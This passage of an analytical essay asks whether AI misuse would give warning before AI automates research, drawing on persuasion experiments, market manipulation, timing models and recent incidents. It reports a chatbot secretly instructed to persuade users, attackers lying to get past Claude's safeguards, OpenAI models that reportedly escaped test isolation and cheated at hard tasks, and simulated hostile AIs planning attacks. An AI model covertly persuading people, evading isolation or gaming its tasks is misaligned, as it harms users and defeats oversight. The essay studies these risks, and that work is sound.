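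Voting is harder to influence than signing a petition. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, more than 2,000 Americans took part, and about six minutes of conversation moved some of them by 3.9 points on a 100-point preference scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would carry over to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

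### Karnofsky's case against worrying about persuasion

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he was not very worried about AI persuading strangers. He argued that a million more scientists would make a field progress much faster, but a million more experts in persuasion would achieve very little. Political campaigns already spend a lot of money and effort on changing votes, and their best findings are simple advice, such as stressing issues where voters already agree with them. He thought the large effects in AI studies came mostly from asking people about things they hadn't thought about and didn't act on.

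The experiments support him on technique. Coaching made no significant difference to the elite debaters. In the petition study, the best of eight persuasion strategies beat the worst by only 7.5 percentage points. Nobody has found a message that persuades everyone, and larger models don't seem close to producing one.

He looks less right that effects on behaviour are tiny. A rise of almost 20 points in petition signing is large, and in the study that included the elite debaters, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity. However, these actions require fairly little effort or money, and the participants were paid to take part.

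His comparison with science also overlooks a difference between writing messages and holding conversations. One good advertisement can reach millions of voters, and a millionth expert working on it would add almost nothing. But a conversation needs one persuader for each listener, and human campaigns have never had enough to talk to everybody. AI could supply the rest, which would matter a good deal if people were willing to talk to it.

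### Whether anyone is listening

The best test of that condition is an eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Karnofsky had named Joshua Kalla's research as a likely source of early warning about AI persuasion. (Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded, paid for the experiment.)

The team built its own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only in passing, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly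 persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

Conversations rarely gave the covert chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of the topic. The team then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of users still never saw a mention.

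Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, their average change was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The remarks were probably too brief and cautious to change many minds. The models were able to change opinions. In an earlier test on the same platform, the team paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, and their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations.

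A less cautious chatbot might persuade more people, but they would be more likely to notice the attempt. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and users quickly noticed. Persuasion is harder for an outside operator, who doesn't have a chatbot owner's regular users and must first get strangers to talk to a fake account.

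Small effects can still decide close elections. If a third of voters used a biased chatbot and covert persuasion moved 1% of them from one side to the other, the winning margin would change by two thirds of a percentage point. But the estimate of one point is too uncertain to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The team also chose basic income partly because most Americans haven't formed firm opinions about it, which is much less true of presidential candidates.

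Cost estimates lead to a similar conclusion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. At those prices, persuading 100,000 voters would cost $4.8 million to $7.4 million instead of $10 million. A government could easily afford either sum, so the saving hardly changes what it can do. The harder problem is finding enough people who will talk to a chatbot about politics, though according to the study, this should become easier as more people use chatbots.

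AI agents running influence operations mainly lack an audience. AI research doesn't require one, and an AI that could replace every researcher at a leading company wouldn't automatically have one. Such an AI might be better at deciding which communities to approach and when to change course, so the two activities are partly limited by the same skills. But a government with a television network already has an audience and can give much weaker agents access to it. The most effective operations may therefore keep people in charge of distribution for a long time and still do as much harm.

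### Which developers treat persuasion as a severe risk

Karnofsky was less dismissive in 2024, when he proposed the persuasion tripwire, set at AI that dramatically increases the effect of professional persuasion per dollar. He suggested testing this by asking experts to design the best AI-based campaign they could and comparing its cost per changed vote with that of advertising or canvassing. On the estimates above, chatbots are 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective as traditional campaigning, which is probably not a dramatic improvement.

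AI companies disagree on whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks. Anthropic made no commitments about it in 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and chose to address it through usage rules and misuse investigations. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework.

The tests also vary in quality. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that nearly all the models in one of its tests changed a simulated voter's opinion more than half the time. The voter was OpenAI's o4-mini, and a model instructed to hold a conversation is a poor substitute for a person, who can end it at any time.

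Karnofsky warned that if developers forbid political persuasion, the main users of persuasive AI could be those willing to break the rules or steal a model. He suggested that the best response might sometimes be to allow persuasive AI widely so that no side has an advantage. The success of the small Llama model makes his warning more pressing, since its developer can't withdraw the model.

### Market manipulation without general ability

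Market manipulation covers several different schemes. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before they go through, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. In a pump-and-dump scheme, the organisers buy a cheap asset, spread false good news about it and sell to the people who believed them. Tacit collusion occurs when competitors keep their profits artificially high without agreeing to do so.

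Some market manipulation needs very little machine intelligence. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, had used customised trading software from his parents' house years before capable AI agents existed.

Trading programs may collude tacitly even if nobody intends them to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which well-informed traders used programs trained by reinforcement learning. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

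The programs reached this result in two ways. In some markets they learned to punish one another. If prices showed that a rival had traded too aggressively, the others did the same for a while and everyone's profits fell. This makes restraint worthwhile when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

where C is a trader's profit per period while all show restraint, D is the profit from breaking ranks once, N is the profit per period after restraint collapses, and δ is the value of a dollar next period compared with one now. If C is 10, D is 18 and N is 6, restraint pays when δ is at least two thirds. Traders who act every few seconds value the next period almost as much as the present one, so they easily meet this condition.

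In other markets, the programs colluded because they learned badly. After a few unlucky losses, they avoided aggressive trading and never tried it often enough to learn that it was profitable. A more capable AI might not make that mistake, so this kind of harm could decrease as AI improves.

The experiment simulated a market with far fewer participants than a real one. Unintended collusion isn't misuse, but someone could deliberately exploit the same tendency by selling identical trading programs to competing firms. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading models might facilitate collusion or manipulation without their managers' knowledge. It also warned that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

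### Money, accounts and surveillance

Agents have shown more skill at stealing from financial software than at manipulating prices. In December 2025 Anthropic published tests on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. In a simulator, agents exploited contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, taking a total of $4.6 million. When two of the models searched 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws, each found two new flaws, together worth only $3,694, and running one of the models cost almost that much.

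Those models are now a year old, and newer ones are far better at hacking. But in this kind of hacking the thief takes money directly from the software, so it is only weak evidence about whether an agent could move a share price and keep the profit.

Moving a large market takes a lot of money. A common rule of thumb for the effect of a trade on a price is

price change ≈ σ × √(Q / V)

where σ is the asset's usual daily price movement, Q is the amount traded and V is the normal daily volume. Suppose an obscure share moves 5% on a typical day, with $200,000 of trading. Buying another $200,000 would raise its price by about 5%. For a large company whose shares move 2% a day on $5 billion of trading, the same 5% rise would take about $31 billion. The rule isn't reliable for trades that large, but it shows why a clever agent with a small account would have to settle for obscure shares.

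A manipulator can also move prices with false news instead of money. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Press reports at the time estimated that the S&P 500 share index lost about $136 billion in value before recovering a few minutes later. Writing the message was a very short task, and taking over the account required a kind of hacking that agents are increasingly able to do. But the brief fall in prices was much less harmful than the destruction of $136 billion worth of property would have been, because most shareholders lost nothing once prices recovered.

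To profit from such a hoax, an agent would need a trading account in advance. Brokers check their customers' identities, and exchanges and regulators keep records of who traded just before a suspicious price movement. Manipulation by agents would probably begin in cryptocurrency markets, which often have weaker checks, but most of the assets there are much smaller.

The public record doesn't reliably show how often AI agents already manipulate markets. AI developers can see what users ask their models to write but usually can't see the trades that follow. Exchanges can see the trades but can't easily tell whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent decided on them. Anthropic sorted the misuse in its September report into seven areas, none of which is market manipulation.

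The main things an agent lacks for large-scale market manipulation are capital, accounts in an acceptable name and a way to avoid surveillance. An AI that could automate research might earn the capital by trading honestly, but its research ability wouldn't get it through an identity check. A dishonest investment firm already has the money and the accounts, and could give them to agents far too weak to do AI research. If large-scale manipulation by agents still arrives after automated research, market surveillance will probably explain the delay better than a bottleneck common to both.

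## Whether misuse would give warning in time

Severe misuse would be useful as a warning only if people recognised it and still had time to act. The argument that misuse comes later ends with two steps: other dangers follow quickly once AI has automated AI research, and the world therefore gets little or no warning. Both steps depend on how fast AI improves compared with how fast people notice and respond.

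### How much automation would speed up progress

Karnofsky gives even odds that AI would make several years' worth of progress in the six to twelve months after it can match human researchers. If "several" means three, AI would improve at three to six times its earlier pace.

He told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect harder problems to cancel this out, because AI would add so many researchers so quickly that the extra effort should outweigh the extra difficulty.

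METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is early evidence for this, since AI can't yet replace Anthropic's researchers. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that second finding, so outsiders can't check it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in a year instead of ninefold. Computing power still grows only threefold, so algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which amounts to three years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally,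 algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

The same assumptions give a rough formula for the overall speed-up:

speed-up = (1 + √L) / 2

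where L is how many times more research labour the company has. Nine times the labour gives a speed-up of 2, and a hundred times gives 5.5. Karnofsky's three to six times would take between 25 and 121 times the labour, or more if ideas get harder to find. A company with a million AI researchers might have that much, but headcount overstates the gain. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve.

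If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

### Whether computing power would limit it

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, and that labour produces better AI. Without more chips, the loop speeds up only if each gain leads to a larger one. If each gain is 0.8 times the one before, even an endless series adds up to only five times the first. If each is 1.1 times the one before, ten gains add up to about 16 times the first, and the gains keep growing.

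Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first part of the loop much stronger than he had believed. They are also evidence that extra labour can help without extra chips, because Anthropic's progress doubled while its computing power grew no faster than before. But chips could become the limit later, and some improvements may work only in models trained at a larger scale, so researchers couldn't find them without more computing power. He thinks the outcome is still uncertain.

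Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway loop, and he thinks society couldn't handle that pace. He doesn't specify the baseline. If it is the pace before AI began to help, Anthropic has already had much of the speed-up, and full automation might raise its current pace by no more than half.

A speed-up of two or three times therefore looks likely, while Karnofsky's larger one remains about as uncertain as he said. The premise that other dangers would follow quickly is also more plausible for some than for others. As Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Hacking tasks have clear answers too, but faster progress on such tasks wouldn't give an influence operation an audience or get a fraudster past a bank's identity check.

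### A timing example

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose a form of misuse requires a quarter of the time horizon that research automation requires. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the misuse would become possible two doublings, or 7.2 months, before research automation.

But most criminals can't use the model on that day. Allow four months until malicious users get an equally good one, three months for them to prepare an attack, and two for other people to recognise what happened. Those delays add up to nine months, so the warning comes 1.8 months after AI has automated research. In general,

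months of warning = d × log₂(H / h) − (access + preparation + recognition)

where d is the doubling time in months, H is the horizon that research automation needs and h is the horizon that misuse needs.

If misuse instead needs four times the horizon, it becomes possible 7.2 months after automation, or 3.6 months if automation has doubled the speed of progress.

| Horizon that misuse needs | Pace of AI progress | Misuse becomes possible | People recognise it |
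|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Unchanged | 7.2 months before automation | 1.8 months after |
| A quarter | Doubles before automation | 3.6 months before | 5.4 months after |
| Four times | Unchanged | 7.2 months after | 16.2 months after |
| Four times | Doubles at automation | 3.6 months after | 12.6 months after |

In the last row, people recognise the misuse sooner when progress is faster, but AI improves more before they do. Time horizons grow about 23-fold in 16.2 months at the present pace and 128-fold in 12.6 months at double the pace, so people would be learning about a model that was already badly out of date.

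Misuse can give warning before research is automated only if it requires less than about a sixth of the horizon that automation requires. For people to have 18 months to respond as well, it must require less than about 1/180. If automating research requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, that limit is 11 hours, which public models have already passed. On these assumptions, only misuse that is possible today could give enough warning.

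Some responses would take longer than 18 months. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

### Which delay matters most

Each month of delay costs a month of warning, so the most important delays are those that could vary most.

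How much warning misuse would give depends partly on who has access to capable models. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October, near the top of AISI's range of four to seven. Moonshot AI has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have narrowed the gap.

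These lags don't include the time a company has a model before releasing it. The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model that was "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

But attackers often don't wait for open-weight models. The extortionist and the Chinese espionage group of 2025 both used Claude through Anthropic's service and lied about their purpose. For them, the access delay ended when Anthropic released a good enough model.

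Changing one or two assumptions in the first example gives very different results:

| Change | When people recognise the danger |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 months after automation |
| Attackers get past the safeguards of a public model at once | 2.2 months before |
| Attackers wait seven months for an open-weight model | 4.8 months after |
| The company also keeps its model internal for three months | 7.8 months after |
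| Recognition takes a year | 11.8 months after |
| The model causes an accident in the company's own tests | 5.2 months before |

Preparation probably matters least, because criminals can practise with a weaker model while they wait for a better one. Access could plausibly take from no time to ten months. Recognition varies even more, since it can take days or never happen.

The last row describes accidents, a kind of warning that the argument about misuse tends to leave out. An accident can happen without a criminal first gaining access and preparing, so it could reveal a dangerous ability before any criminal had it, if the company noticed the accident and told people. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from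 its models.

### What a warning needs to work

Karnofsky fears that AI could cause a disaster like Chernobyl without anyone realizing AI was responsible. Many business customers use AI under agreements that require the developer to delete every record of what the model did. If an AI agent caused a catastrophe under such an agreement, investigators might find only the login details of the person it was working for, and blame that person. He suggests keeping records securely for a limited time, or rewarding customers who share them, perhaps with higher usage limits.

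Neither measure would help if a criminal ran an open-weight model on his own computers.

A response requires more than recognition. One framework for judging warning shots lists eight conditions. The event has to be likely to happen, and to happen early enough. It has to be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People have to attribute it to AI, and it has to turn them against further AI development rather than make them want more of it. Finally, someone has to have a workable policy ready.

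How strongly people react to a cyberattack can depend more on how much it disrupts daily life than on the hackers' skill. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, a considerable technical achievement that made little impression abroad. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved.

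A pandemic would make a far stronger impression than either, but people might never attribute it to AI. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and showing that a model had helped design a virus would be even harder. Governments might also respond by paying for more AI to develop vaccines.

The condition about turning against AI is too strict for most misuse. Someone who wants to stop the development of superintelligence may need that reaction, but a wave of AI fraud could be an adequate warning even if it only led banks to improve their checks.

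### Whether crude attacks guarantee a warning

The strongest argument for expecting warnings is that somebody will always attack too early. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) makes this argument with simple simulations. In one, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare an attack on humanity. The right answer is ten, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after 7.5 years, which is still too early to succeed.

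titotal applies the same reasoning to people who misuse AI, though less confidently, because few people want to rule the world. Many more would like to rob a bank vault or seize a large company. Those aims also need less capable AI, so attempts at them should come first and put everyone else on guard.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit this prediction well. Attackers used agents that exaggerated their results and left obvious traces, and these attackers went after money and data long before anyone attempted a catastrophe. To decide to attack, a person only has to believe that the AI will work, even if it is unreliable.

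But titotal accepts that the argument fails if AI improves extremely fast, because a model could go from harmless to catastrophic before anyone had learned from the crude attempts. Slower progress can cause the same problem. In a variant of the simulation that runs for 50 years, early AIs think they need about a century to prepare, while later ones need only a year, so the later, more competent AIs attack first. The guarantee therefore partly depends on AI not improving much faster than attackers can prepare, contrary to the fourth premise.

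A failed attack can also reassure people. titotal thinks a single laughable attempt might give them a false sense of security, but can't believe they would ignore a series of increasingly serious ones.

### Whether people would draw the right lesson

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can ignore a series of warning signs when each is only slightly worse than the last, because no single sign is news. AI models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. People in 2010 might have expected this to alarm the world, but when it happened, people dismissed the cases as rare, contrived or role-play.

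The supplement also warns that people may react strongly but draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have recognized the trick. After COVID-19, governments could have banned the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, whether or not a laboratory had caused the pandemic, but according to the supplement, such research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025.

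Both sides cite the attacks of September 11, 2001. titotal argues that people overreact to frightening new threats, noting that about 3,000 deaths led to two decades of airport security measures. The supplement points out that the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Both can be right, because a shock can produce a very large response, but the response tends to follow existing plans.

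This makes preparation more important than the size of the shock. It also suggests that misuse would be a better warning about further misuse than about automated research. After a large AI-assisted theft, banks and police would know roughly what to do, but few people would conclude that AI companies should slow their research.

### What people did after the incidents

OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026). The company at first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The two problems need different fixes. Better isolation would keep an agent in its test environment, but it wouldn't stop the agent from trying to cheat.

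In its technical report, OpenAI promises stronger isolation, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central process for handling incidents. It also concludes that attackers may start using groups of autonomous agents. The supplement had criticised AI companies for responding to bad behaviour by retraining the model without finding out what went wrong. OpenAI's investigation is more serious than that criticism would lead readers to expect.

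The report also describes other early signs that OpenAI missed. OpenAI's agents had been communicating in unexpected ways since May and had caused an outage in early July.

After the Chinese espionage campaign, Anthropic recommended that defenders use AI too. That may well be good advice, but it also matches the supplement's prediction that people would treat an attack with AI as a reason to use more of it.

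Public agencies in Britain, Switzerland and India reported attacks or warned about them in 2026. Such announcements help potential victims protect themselves, but they don't restrict which models attackers can get. Moonshot AI still published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is strong at hacking, four months after the Hugging Face attack.

So far, the incidents have worked better as technical warnings than as political ones. This may be reasonable, since none of them did severe damage, but it counts against the hope that small incidents will automatically lead to large precautions.

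### Tests and disclosures as warnings

Tests can give warning without anyone being harmed and without the wait for criminals to get a model. In the first timing example, a one-month test would reveal the ability to commit the misuse 6.2 months before automation, instead of 1.8 months after it.

Some tests have already impressed people more than the attacks did. Cotra thinks no other AI risk news of the past two years or so has mattered as much as METR's report on Anthropic, and she ranks it far above the attack on Hugging Face. (She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.) Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also responded to AI's role in research rather than to a disaster. Brinsa reports that in September he called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern.

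But measurement has its own recognition delay. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with the year before and published the result in November 2026, so people outside the company got the best evidence of a doubling about 13 months after the faster period began. Some delay is unavoidable because a change of pace takes time to measure, but 13 months is much longer than the two months the timing example allows for recognising an attack.

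Companies also control what outsiders learn. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is sensible and will apply to nearly all the best evidence about automated research. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

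Public statements can also lag behind private ones, as Anthropic's did in August. By early November, according to Cotra, the company said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but she thought it had already met it.

People may not believe even open disclosures. Mowshowitz didn't expect METR's result to surprise so many experts, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. Outsiders had some reason to discount these claims, because AI companies benefit when people think their products are improving quickly.

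### The grey zone

Tests can also leave everyone unsure how large a risk is. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but nobody can yet show that it is high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous that companies would cross early enough to leave time to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

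A calculation shows why the zone can be so wide. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and will support burdensome restrictions only above 50%. A test result that is twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one raises the 1% to about 2%. Seven independent results of that strength would be needed to pass 50%. A harmful event that was 100 times as likely if the model was dangerous would be just enough by itself. Tests seldom give such strong evidence, especially when they leave out real opponents or use a stand-in for the dangerous task.

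Gathering better evidence takes time too. Anthropic studied weapons risks for more than nine months without a conclusive result. At the latest doubling time, time horizons grow more than fivefold in nine months, so the model tested in a careful study may no longer be in use when the study ends.

Karnofsky concludes that a company shouldn't commit to pausing alone in the grey zone, because he expects that competitors would carry on and most people would see the pause as a false alarm. But he accepts that pausing to warn others might sometimes be the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics. Critics can reasonably reply that this conclusion suits a company that wants to keep developing AI, and that a costly pause would be more convincing than another report.

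Uncertain evidence has been enough to prompt less demanding precautions, such as Anthropic's stronger protections against weapons-related misuse and its decision to hold back Mythos. Test results can therefore lead to precautions without a harmful event happening first, when a company is willing to bear the burden itself. They are much less likely to do so when the response requires competitors or governments to give something up.
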